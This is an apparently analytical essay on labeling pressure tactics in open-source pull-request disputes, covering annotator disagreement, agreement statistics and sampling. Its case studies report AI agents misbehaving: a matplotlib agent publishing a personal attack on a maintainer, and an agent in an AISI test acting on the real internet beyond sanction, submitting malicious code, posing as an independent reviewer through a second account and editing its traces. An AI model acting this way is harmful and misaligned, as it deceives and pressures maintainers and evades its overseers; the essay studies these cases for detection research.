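| The issue was for human newcomers | Right, if the maintainers had already said so | Nothing that changes this |
| The rules banned agents | Unclear | Depends on when the ban took effect |
| New code needed a human who understood it | Probably right, since the agent seemed to be working alone | Stronger, since its operator described leaving it alone |
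| The change wasn't worth making | Apparently wrong, since the project had asked for it | Right, since the maintainers found the gain too fragile |

Only the first of these is the stated reason. Shambaugh explains that he spent more time describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken him to make it, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. A project that has publicly asked for a change normally can't easily reject a working version as unwanted, but this request was meant for newcomers.

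The written rules are less clear. In a copy from November 2025, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* called such issues "particularly suited for new contributors" but welcomed any contributions. An annotator therefore has to read the discussion under the issue, which Shambaugh cited when he closed the pull request, to check whether the maintainers had reserved the issue before the agent submitted its change. If they had, the label is "right on the stated ground".

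An annotator could easily make a mistake about Matplotlib's ban on agents, because the rules changed. Under the November copy, contributors had to understand their changes and the project could reject low-value AI contributions, but there was no ban on agents. The ban existed by 23 February 2026, when members of another project, NuttX, were discussing whether to adopt Matplotlib's rules. In that discussion, Jehudi (2026) quoted a rule that strictly forbade posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. By June, Matplotlib had also announced that it would close AI-generated pull requests for good first issues.

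Someone who consulted the guide in June would find two clear breaches, but the maintainers may have added both rules after Shambaugh closed the pull request, perhaps because of this dispute. Matplotlib keeps the guide's text with its code, so an annotator can look up when each rule was added.

The technical ground came last, when the maintainers decided in further discussion, as Shambaugh reports, that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth the effort. The gain was just as fragile on the day he closed the pull request, so this ground already existed even though nobody had noticed it. An annotator who doesn't accept the newcomer ground can therefore still choose "right on another ground". Annotators would label the rejection wrong only if they considered technical merit alone and used only the evidence available that day.

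A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human newcomer would have wasted the same effort, and that rejecting the change over its performance would have avoided the quarrel. The first point is a fair criticism of how the project prepared the issue. But Shambaugh couldn't have cited the performance weakness, because the maintainers hadn't discovered it yet.

### Matplotlib: was the follow-up pressure?

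Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the incident, quotes the agent's comment on the closed pull request. The agent told Shambaugh to judge the code rather than the coder and said that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. Without the link, an annotator could reasonably label the comment a rude but legitimate objection to a decision.

The linked post, however, is a personal attack, which is enough for the pressure label. It speculates that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI, calls him insecure, and accuses him of protecting "his little fiefdom".

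Whether the post used publicity as leverage is less certain, because contributors are free to criticize a decision on their own blogs. The log makes leverage more likely, since it lists the post under the heading "Counterattack", includes the lesson that "research is weaponizable", and contains a plan to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down". But it contains no explicit statement that the purpose was to get the code merged. An annotator could record the personal attack as certain and the leverage as probable.

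The agent also considered appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers. If it had done only that, and politely, the follow-up would have been legitimate. Its later apology isn't a follow-up, because the agent didn't use it to try to change the decision. The agent deleted its first comment because the link was broken and posted a corrected one. The dataset should count the two comments as a single act.

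Annotators need to read the discussion thread as well as the agent's blog post. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog instead of reading his account or the full discussion. He is not a neutral observer, but the post was written to persuade, and an annotator who read only the post might also side with the agent.

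### What part did the operator play?

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator described the agent as a social experiment in fixing bugs in scientific software and said that most of their messages to it were very short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

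One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The sentences before and after it are denials, so a "not" is probably missing. The dataset should still keep the original wording and put the likely correction in a note, because the sentence is a confession if the correction is wrong.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a programming "God" and contained instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

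Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Activity data support the first possibility. Shambaugh found that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. But the operator could have sent instructions at any point, and nobody can verify an anonymous statement. Willison thought the behavior plausible for such an agent, but noted that a person could trivially prompt one to do this while staying in full control.

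The pressure label is the same in every scenario, because a follow-up can come from the contributor or from someone acting for the contributor. Which scenario is true does matter for research that compares agents with people. Shambaugh gives at least a 95% chance that an AI wrote the post, but only a 75% chance that it did so on its own initiative. The case can therefore be used with little risk to test whether detectors recognize AI-written pressure, but it is much weaker evidence of how often agents pressure maintainers unprompted.

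### The AI Security Institute's test, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks, with internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press for its approval.

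The agent presented its pull request as a fix for a crash. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, spotted malicious code in it and posted a warning. The account that had submitted the change denied that the code was malicious, and a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed. The agent controlled both accounts. Demir told Reuters that their replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his suspicions with a chatbot and stood by the warning. The project's creator rejected the change "for security reasons".

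The rejection is easy to label because the stated reason was true and plainly sufficient, and AISI, which ran the agent, confirms that the code was malicious. If the creator had closed the pull request without comment before Demir's warning, the label would have been "right on another ground".

The second account's comment is much harder to label. Projects want strangers to read proposed code and report what they find, and the account appeared to be doing that.

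| What the annotator has | Label for the second account's comment |
|---|---|
| The comment alone | Legitimate |
| The whole thread, with Demir's warning | Legitimate, perhaps with a note that the claim is false |
| Evidence that both accounts are new and posted minutes apart | Suspected invented support |
| AISI's records of the agent's work | Pressure, with confirmed invented support |

AISI's records leave no real doubt that the two accounts were coordinated. Willison reproduces part of AISI's technical report, including a summary of the model's reasoning. The agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial so that the two would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

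If a real engineer had misread the code and posted the same endorsement, it would have been an honest mistake. The endorsement is pressure because the accounts are connected, so a detector that scores each comment separately can't detect it. The dataset should link the accounts and label their comments as one act. Annotators will rarely be able to link accounts as confidently as AISI did, because AISI had the agent's transcripts and researchers collecting threads from GitHub won't have them.

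The first account's denial was a lie, but it doesn't count as pressure by itself because the codebook has no category for lies about code. If it had one, annotators would have to decide whether the contributor knew better every time a technical claim was mistaken. A note about the lie is enough here, because the invented supporter already justifies the pressure label.

The timing of the second account's comment is also a problem. It came after Demir's warning but before the creator's decision, so strictly speaking it wasn't a follow-up. It would be better to record whether each act came before or after a rejection, and report the two groups separately, than to leave such cases out. Leaving them out would exclude pressure that succeeds before anyone rejects anything.

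AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how much it believed the situation was fictional. This uncertainty affects neither label, because the codebook describes conduct rather than motives. Anyone who cites the case as evidence of what agents intend should mention the uncertainty.

The thread would also be hard to find now. When people challenged its pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI and GitHub later removed what it had left behind. Reuters confirmed Demir's story through archived messages and emails from the time. A dataset built from GitHub threads months later will tend to miss the deceptions that GitHub considered serious enough to remove, so researchers should save copies of threads as the disputes happen.

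### The complaints before the xz backdoor

In 2022 Lasse Collin was the unpaid maintainer of xz, which most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending him useful patches since late 2021. In April someone calling himself Jigar Kumar began to complain on the project's public mailing list that one of Tan's patches was still pending. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz was still maintained.

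Collin apologized for being slow and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role. In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens sympathized, then suggested that he hand the project over. By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

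Tan later gained the authority to publish new versions. Two of them, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that could have let its maker control other people's computers through their remote login software. Andres Freund, an engineer investigating unusually slow logins, exposed it on 29 March 2024.

An annotator working in the summer of 2022 would have found no rejection to judge. The patch was still waiting, and Collin had already merged others by Tan. The rejection label therefore needs a "not applicable" value, separate from "undeterminable", for cases where the record clearly shows that no rejection occurred.

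Annotators would probably have labeled most of the messages legitimate. Ens had asked a reasonable question. Kumar was ruder, and annotators might have disagreed over whether saying that Collin no longer cared was a personal attack or a criticism of the maintenance. The "empty repetition" label wouldn't have applied, since Collin had never given a final answer.

After the backdoor was discovered, people reread the messages. Kumar and Ens seemed to have left almost no trace elsewhere, and their complaints had helped Tan gain control. *An Obvious Statement About Open Source*, a conference talk (Neugebauer, 2024), describes that year as the first known time that "maintainer burnout itself was weaponized".

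That is probably the right reading, but nobody has publicly proved that Kumar and Ens worked for or with Tan. Many people on mailing lists leave little trace elsewhere and are impatient for a new release. Under the codebook, the messages should therefore count as suspected rather than confirmed invented support. A count that leaves out suspected cases would omit the best-known campaign of pressure on a maintainer.

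### Revising a label with hindsight

The backdoor is a legitimate reason to reconsider the xz messages because it makes one explanation of who wrote them far more likely, but their wording is no more threatening than it was in 2022. An annotator who knows about the backdoor may still read ordinary impatience as threatening, and then do the same when labeling other mailing lists.

Annotators can check whether the discovery of the backdoor influenced their labels by asking how they would label Kumar's and Ens's messages if both turned out to be real users with no connection to Tan. The messages should then get the labels they would have received in 2022, even though the backdoor would still be real. If an annotator would still call them pressure, the discovery influenced the label.

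Revising labels also changes what the error rates measure. If a detector had not flagged Ens's first question in 2022, a careful reader at the time could not have called that a mistake, but the detector would have missed part of what was probably a campaign. The dataset should therefore hold two pressure labels, one based on what somebody could have known then and one based on everything known now.

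Suppose 100 follow-ups were pressure, and 80 were recognizable as such at the time while the other 20 were recognizable only through later evidence. If a detector catches 72 of the 80 and 2 of the 20, its false negative rate is 10% for recognizable pressure and 26% for all pressure. The 10% rate is a fair measure of how well the detector classifies the text it receives, but the 26% rate is closer to what a maintainer relying on it would experience.

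The same applies to false positives. If a detector had flagged Ens's first question, the flag would be an error under the old label and correct under the new one. The correct flag would probably have been luck, because many honest users ask whether a project is still maintained, and a detector that flagged them all would be useless.

### The fields a record needs

The table shows how the three cases might look in the dataset. The confidence levels are rough judgments, for illustration.

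| Field | Matplotlib | AISI test | xz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | The issue was for human contributors | Security | None, since there was no rejection |
| Later evidence | Fragile speed gain, operator's statement | AISI's report | The backdoor |
| Linked accounts | The agent's GitHub account and its blog | Two accounts, confirmed | Kumar, Ens and Tan, suspected |
| Acts off the platform | The attack post | Emails under invented names | The whole campaign, on a mailing list |
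| Date of labeling | At the attack, then after the operator's statement | Before and after AISI's report | As of June 2022, then after March 2024 |
| Confidence in the rejection label | High | Very high | Not applicable |
| Confidence in the pressure label | Very high | Very high | Low for the 2022 label, fairly high for the revised one |

The dataset should record the stated ground in the maintainer's own words, with a copy of the rules in force when it was given. Each piece of later evidence needs two dates, one for when the fact became true and one for when somebody discovered it. Only the first date decides whether the fact can count toward the rejection label.

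Evidence should also come from original documents wherever possible. Shambaugh found that an Ars Technica article about the incident included AI-fabricated quotes attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, but an annotator who had already copied the quotes into the dataset would have labeled words Shambaugh never wrote.

For each link between accounts, or between an act off the platform and whoever was responsible for it, the record should include the reason for believing the link exists and whether it is confirmed or suspected. Researchers who later learn more can then revise one link without reinvestigating the whole case.

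A new label should never overwrite an old one. If the dataset keeps both labels and their dates, researchers can measure how often labels change and whether the change is usually from legitimate follow-up to pressure or the reverse. They can also score a detector against the labels that were available when somebody used it.

Annotators need to record their confidence separately for each label, each link between accounts, and who or what wrote the text. In the matplotlib case, a single overall score would combine near certainty about the personal attack with considerable doubt about the operator.

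These cases are more useful for training annotators than for testing detectors. All three are famous, so a detector built on a recent language model may identify them by name and repeat commentators' conclusions. If it does, success on the xz messages would be weak evidence that it could handle similar complaints from an unknown person on another mailing list.

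## What should be done when annotators disagree?

Two people who follow the same codebook will still label some follow-ups differently. The right response depends on why they disagree, which an agreement score doesn't show.

### Four reasons for disagreement

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They trace annotation problems to five sources. Here are four, with invented examples from the image library's dispute. The fifth, the annotator's identity, comes up later.

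| Reason | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One annotator misses a threat in the last line of a long comment. | Correct the label, and retrain an annotator who often does this |
| Unclear codebook | A contributor says that he will "warn other users" about the crash, and the codebook doesn't cover warnings. | Decide whether a warning is a threat, write the rule down, and relabel similar threads |
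| Missing context | A comment refers to an email that the annotators haven't seen. | Find the email, or mark the pressure label as undeterminable |
| Different views of how much insistence is acceptable | A fourth polite message makes one tiny point, which one annotator calls a new argument and the other calls repetition. | Keep both answers |

Mistaking the other three causes of disagreement for carelessness can be unfair to annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who responded to low agreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay for it. Widespread disagreement more likely meant that the instructions or the data were at fault.

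Researchers can find out why annotators disagree by showing them some of the same threads again a few weeks later. An annotator who contradicts herself was probably careless or found the case very close. If two annotators both stick to their answers, each can name the sentence and rule she relied on. This usually exposes a gap in the codebook or a missing document, and any disagreement that remains is probably about values. Few researchers repeat items like this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported doing so.

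In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) sorted disagreements this way for 47 English Reddit comments, each labeled by three people. The annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and counted different answers that were both right as agreement, agreement reached at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings. However, the annotators judged their own disagreements, and they had already agreed that all 47 comments implied something toxic.

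Sandri and colleagues, cited in the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about whether a comment is offensive at all. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) adds a category for true randomness, which no improvement to the codebook would remove.

A rule can also hide a difference in values. The codebook allows a contributor to ask for unstated reasons about once a week. Two annotators who apply that limit will agree, even if one thinks weekly reminders wear people down. It would therefore help to also ask annotators whether they personally think the contributor was too insistent, and to store that answer separately.

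### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at her own observed rates.

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 threads for whether they contain any pressure. Each marks 20 threads, but only 10 threads are on both lists.

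| | Second annotator: pressure | Second annotator: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: pressure** | 10 | 10 |
| **First annotator: legitimate** | 10 | 970 |

The two annotators agree on 980 of the 1,000 threads, so *p*ₒ is 0.98. By chance, both would mark a thread as pressure with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and as legitimate with probability 0.98 × 0.98, which add up to a *p*ₑ of 0.9608. Kappa is therefore 0.0192 ÷ 0.0392, or about 0.49.

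The 98% agreement comes almost entirely from threads that nobody would call pressure. If pressure were as common as legitimate disagreement and the annotators still disagreed on 20 threads, *p*ₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.96.

The low kappa reflects a real problem when testing a detector. A detector that reproduced the first annotator's labels exactly would have a false negative rate of 50% against the second annotator's labels, but a false positive rate of only about 1% (10 of 980).

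Kappa can fall even further when one label dominates. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), annotators rating summaries gave exactly the same rating 78.6% of the time, yet kappa was −0.11. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of zero on samples where one annotator gave every item the same label.

Some researchers switch to coefficients with a different chance term. Gwet's AC1 uses 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of positive labels, and PABAK always uses 0.5. For the 1,000 threads, AC1 is 0.98 and PABAK is 0.96. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that both can be positive even when annotators label at random. If two annotators each picked 20 of the 1,000 threads at random, they would share fewer than one on average. Kappa would be about zero, but AC1 would be about 0.96 and PABAK about 0.92.

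So neither coefficient solves the problems with kappa. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement, the prevalence and at least one alternative. They also advise checking agreement on positive and negative labels separately. In the example, each annotator agrees with half of the other's pressure labels and 99% of the other's legitimate labels. These percentages are easier to interpret than any of the coefficients.

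### Agreement on easy and hard questions

Published kappa values suggest that people can learn to agree on why a maintainer closed a pull request, but find it harder to agree on how people behaved. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, two researchers coded the reasons for 50 rejections and reached a kappa of 0.55. They discussed every disagreement, revised their categories and coded another 50. Kappa across all 100 was 0.91. This may overstate how reliable the new categories are, because the 100 include the 50 whose disagreements the researchers had already resolved. Agreement on the second 50 alone would have been a better test.

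Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) show how much the choice of cases matters in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*. Two of them labeled two sets of conversations as toxic or not, one that software had flagged as difficult and one sample of mostly ordinary conversations.

| What the annotators judged | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Why a pull request was rejected, first round | 0.55 | *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* |
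| The same, after discussion and new categories | 0.91 | *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* |
| Whether a rejection reflected the agent's failure | About 0.90 | *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* |
| How people were involved in a merged pull request | 1.0 | *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* |
| Whether a difficult GitHub conversation was toxic | 0.78 | Rahman, Imran and Damevski |
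| Whether a mostly ordinary GitHub conversation was toxic | 0.978 | Rahman, Imran and Damevski |
| Whether a Reddit comment might be toxic | 0.42 on average | Schouten and colleagues |

The last value is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.60 across six languages, and the experts who labeled English and Dutch agreed no better than the students who labeled the other four. The values in the table aren't strictly comparable because the studies had different categories and prevalences. Rahman, Imran and Damevski's two annotators also worked from a language model's labels, which may have raised their agreement because both could have followed the same suggestion.

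A low first agreement score is normal and worth publishing. Agreement on pressure labels will probably be closer to that for the toxicity judgments than to that for the rejection reasons, at least for polite insistence, so a first-round kappa of 0.5 would be unsurprising.

### Four ways to combine labels

**Majority vote** is the simplest method. It works well when annotators make occasional, unrelated mistakes, but badly when most of them share a misunderstanding. OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) acknowledges that it can also erase reasonable minority views on subjective questions.

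Discussion is the best way to resolve disagreements caused by an overlooked sentence or a missing document. It is less suitable for disagreements about values, which no additional fact will settle. As with re-review panels, the dataset should keep the labels annotators gave before the discussion.

**A model of annotator error.** Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often the people who compile patients' records make mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. Their method also estimates the answers. For pressure labels it works like this:

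1. Give each thread a starting probability of pressure, such as the share of annotators who voted for it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and estimate the prevalence of pressure. Also estimate how often each annotator marks real pressure as pressure, and how often she marks legitimate follow-ups as pressure.
3. Use these rates to recalculate each thread's probability. Multiply the prevalence by the chance of each annotator's vote if the thread is pressure, do the same for a legitimate thread, and divide the first product by the sum of the two.
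4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of step 3 that overturns a majority. In terms of pressure, prevalence is 20% and three annotators vote as follows:

| Annotator | Marks real pressure as pressure | Marks legitimate follow-ups as pressure | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Pressure |
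| Second | 65% | 30% | Pressure |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Legitimate |

The product for pressure is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. The product for a legitimate follow-up is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The probability of pressure is therefore only 11%, although two of the three annotators voted for it. The first two often mark legitimate follow-ups as pressure, so their votes are weak evidence, while the third rarely misses real pressure.

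With only two annotators, the method must estimate five unknowns (the prevalence and two rates for each annotator) from three independent proportions, so researchers need outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combined labels from two language models, started the calculation from 400 human labels.

Small datasets are also a problem for Dawid and Skene's method. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) combined ratings by five language models and compared the results with human ratings. On full datasets of 360 to 19,725 items, Dawid and Skene's method did better than a plain average. On random samples of 50 items, it did slightly worse than the average on one of three datasets, and its lead shrank on the other two. Ahn was proposing a rival method, and the problem may be smaller with yes-or-no labels, which require fewer estimates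 than a rating scale. But pressure is rare, so 1,000 threads might contain only 20 with pressure from which to estimate how often each annotator misses it.

A more basic limitation is the assumption that each thread has one true label. Suppose a quarter of the annotators are maintainers who consistently object to insistence that the other annotators find acceptable. The calculation will probably discount their votes as inaccurate, although they are only applying a different standard.

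The dataset can also record all the annotators' votes without reducing them to a single label. If three of five annotators saw pressure in a follow-up, researchers count it as 0.6 of a case of pressure and 0.4 of a legitimate follow-up when they calculate error rates.

Suppose five annotators label 100 follow-ups. They unanimously call 10 pressure and 80 legitimate, and split three to two for pressure on the other 10. A detector flags only the 10 that were unanimously called pressure. Under majority vote, there are 20 cases of pressure, and the false negative rate is 50%. If each split case counts as 0.6 of a case, there are 16, of which the detector misses 6, or 37.5%. If the researchers drop the split cases, the rate is zero. The detector is the same each time, so a false negative rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers combined the votes.

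### One answer or several?

The case for a single label is partly practical. A detector makes a yes-or-no decision about each follow-up, and measuring its false positive rate requires someone to decide which follow-ups were legitimate. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees believed that their data were genuinely ambiguous but still needed one label for each item. Many questions about pressure also have a factual answer, such as whether three accounts have the same owner, and an annotator who guesses wrong about this has made an error rather than offered a valuable alternative perspective.

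Disagreement is most worth keeping when the facts are clear and annotators still differ. Schouten and colleagues found many defensible readings, and a majority vote would have recorded the less popular ones as mistakes. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) shows that examples with low agreement still help train detectors of offensive language, so their labels aren't random. If annotators disagree about a follow-up, a detector score near the middle may be accurate.

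These positions conflict less if researchers apply them to different categories in the codebook. Annotators should investigate invented supporters and false urgency until they have an answer or run out of evidence. For empty repetition and borderline personal attacks, the annotators' disagreement may be the most informative result. The dataset can include every vote as well as one combined label, produced by a method the researchers chose before testing any detector.

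### Who should annotate?

Annotators who are maintainers know how it feels to get a sixth reminder and recognize a project's unwritten rules, but they may sympathize too readily with a fellow maintainer who was wrong. Contributors know how it feels when a maintainer closes weeks of work without a word, but they may excuse too much. Outsiders have less at stake but may not realize that a polite technical question has already been answered three times.

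Maintainers sometimes write toxic comments too. Rahman, Imran and Damevski examined the 16 people who took part in at least ten toxic conversations in their data. Fifteen had administrative rights in at least one project, and all 15 had both written toxic comments and tried to moderate other people's. One closed a pull request with the comment "I don't enjoy being a guinea pig". This suggests that a panel of only maintainers would be a poor choice, although it isn't evidence about maintainers in general, because the researchers selected people who often appeared in toxic threads.

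A better panel would include several people from each group, none of whom label their own projects. The dataset should record each annotator's group and report error rates separately. Suppose that all three groups label the same 1,000 follow-ups and a detector flags 50 of them:

| Whose labels | Labeled as pressure | Of these, flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
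| Maintainers | 60 | 45 | 25% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Outsiders | 40 | 34 | 15% | 1.7% | 68% |
| Contributors | 30 | 27 | 10% | 2.4% | 54% |

An average would hide the dispute between maintainers and contributors over how often the detector is wrong. Maintainers would say that it rarely flags anyone unfairly but misses a quarter of the pressure, while contributors would say that it catches nearly all the pressure but that almost half of its flags are on people who did nothing wrong.

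Researchers should check how well annotators agree within each group before attributing disagreement between maintainers and contributors to their different stakes. If maintainers disagree with one another as much as they disagree with contributors, the disagreement probably reflects differences between individuals.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can label far more threads than people can, but their mistakes may be concentrated in the threads that matter most. Rahman, Imran and Damevski tested Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on 898 GitHub conversations that people had already labeled. It classified all 696 non-toxic conversations correctly but missed 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Its accuracy was still 89%, and its kappa against the human labels was about 0.61. Nemotron isn't among the strongest current models, so others may miss fewer.

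The researchers' solution was to let a small model label everything and to predict where it had gone wrong. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. Ministral, a model with 14 billion parameters, reads a conversation once. It labels it as toxic or not and scores it from 0 to 10 on eight features, including hostility toward people, escalation, subtle criticism and signs of resolution.
2. A second program, the validator, uses only those eight scores to estimate whether the label is wrong. It is a random forest, which combines the verdicts of many simple decision trees, and the researchers trained it on the 898 labeled conversations.
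3. People review the conversations that the validator flags, and their label is final.

The researchers tested the validator on conversations it had not been trained on. It found 69% of Ministral's labeling errors (an implied 54 of 78) while sending 80 of 898 conversations (8.9%) to people. Escalation and subtle criticism were the most useful scores, while hostility toward people contributed little. Ministral apparently handled open abuse fairly well but struggled with tension that stayed polite, and much pressure would take that form.

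The researchers also had a second model, Qwen, label the same conversations, and treated any disagreement as a sign that a label might be wrong. The two models disagreed on 87 conversations, but the published rates imply that Ministral was wrong on only 4 of them. Picking 87 conversations at random would have caught 7 or 8 of its errors. Qwen gave the same wrong label for the other 74 errors.

Other research has found that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model's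 90.5%.

When annotators make the same mistakes, their combined label can look far more certain than it is. Suppose prevalence is 2% and each of three models flags 80% of pressure and 10% of legitimate follow-ups. One flag raises the probability of pressure to 14%, and three independent flags would raise it to 91%. If the models always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 14% even when all three flag a case. Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method both assume independence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that this assumption can even reverse the combined label and give near certainty in the wrong answer. It proposes methods that estimate how the models' votes depend on one another.

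### What happened on 124,757 conversations

Rahman, Imran and Damevski then applied the pipeline to 124,757 issue and pull request conversations from 340 projects, created between January 2024 and January 2025. The validator flagged 1,874 of them (1.5%), which two of the researchers reviewed in about 16 person-hours. They changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic, which raised the number of toxic conversations from 805 to 946. Only 9% of the flagged conversations had a wrong label, compared with 68% in the test.

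To find errors the validator had missed, the researchers checked 5,000 unflagged conversations. Ministral had mislabeled 4 of the 4,800 it called non-toxic and 7 of the 200 it called toxic. The researchers estimate that 129 errors remain in the whole collection, which puts its accuracy at 99.90%.

Even with that accuracy, a fair share of the toxic conversations could have been missed. The researchers report a false negative rate of 4 in 4,800, but they divide by the number of conversations labeled non-toxic rather than the number of toxic ones. At that rate, the roughly 122,000 unflagged conversations labeled non-toxic would include about 100 toxic ones. Since 946 were found, about one in ten toxic conversations would have been missed, though the researchers' confidence interval allows for anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

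The missed conversations that people relabeled as toxic tended to be long, and correcting their labels made the measured link between toxicity and length 2.5 times as strong. Contested threads also tend to be long, so a model's labels may be least reliable for those threads.

A similar pipeline could work for pressure, but it would need different scores, such as whether a follow-up adds new evidence, whether a maintainer has given a final answer and whether accounts appear to be linked. It would also take reviewers more time. The two reviewers spent about half a minute on each conversation, while Alam and colleagues needed 18 minutes to work out why a pull request had failed.

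People should still label the threads used to test a detector, particularly if the detector is a language model. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. If an annotating model and a detector both overlook polite threats, the dataset will show a false negative rate near zero.

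## How can both error rates be estimated when pressure is rare?

Researchers can estimate both error rates by labeling the follow-ups that a detector flags and a random sample of those it doesn't, then scaling the sample's counts up to all unflagged follow-ups. This usually gives a precise false positive rate. The false negative rate is much less certain because it depends on a few missed cases among thousands of harmless follow-ups.

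### Why random samples and famous cases fall short

A random sample is unbiased, but annotators spend nearly all their time on threads without pressure. At 2% prevalence, 500 random follow-ups contain about 10 cases of pressure. If the detector misses two of the 10, its actual false negative rate could be from 3% to 56%. Toxicity is similarly rare. Rahman, Imran and Damevski found it in 155 of 12,999 pull requests that projects had not accepted (1.19%) and in 0.23% of accepted ones.

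Collecting known cases is quicker but biases both error rates. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies which recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to include unusually clear-cut cases. A dataset made up of the attack on Shambaugh and many polite questions would have the same problem, and nearly any detector would appear accurate on it.

Sarker and colleagues faced a similar problem in their 2025 study. They could check their detector's precision on comments it had flagged, but to measure how much it missed they needed toxic text from another source. They used an existing dataset of locked GitHub issues, relabeled its uncivil sentences, and found that the detector caught 87% of the toxic ones. But somebody had already noticed and locked those discussions, so the detector may catch a smaller share of the toxicity in quieter threads.

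Labeling only flagged follow-ups is even worse, because only the detector's precision can be estimated from the labels. The dataset contains only the pressure that the detector caught, so the false negative rate is zero by construction. Every legitimate follow-up in it is a false positive, so the false positive rate is 100%.

### Stratified sampling and weights

In stratified sampling, researchers divide the follow-ups into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each group, so they can sample likely cases of pressure more heavily. Dividing by the detector's score is the most useful, since missed pressure is probably more common just below the threshold. Dividing by project keeps one busy project from filling the sample, and dividing by type of contributor ensures enough agents and humans to report their error rates separately.

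Sarker and colleagues used scores this way in 2020, because less than 1% of a random selection of their code review comments would have been toxic. They drew 664 comments with a toxicity score between 0 and 0.1, another 664 between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, sampled most heavily from the reports its model was least certain about, but also drew reports at random from both ends of the scale.

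Oversampling distorts the mix, so each labeled follow-up needs a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection. If annotators read 100 of the 2,000 follow-ups in a stratum, each one had a chance of 1 in 20 and counts as 20. The error rates are then:

- False negative rate = total weight of missed pressure ÷ total weight of all pressure
- False positive rate = total weight of flagged legitimate follow-ups ÷ total weight of all legitimate follow-ups

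*Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) tested weighting by repeatedly drawing stratified samples from a population whose answers were all known. The weighted rates generally predicted a classifier's performance in the whole population better than unweighted rates did.

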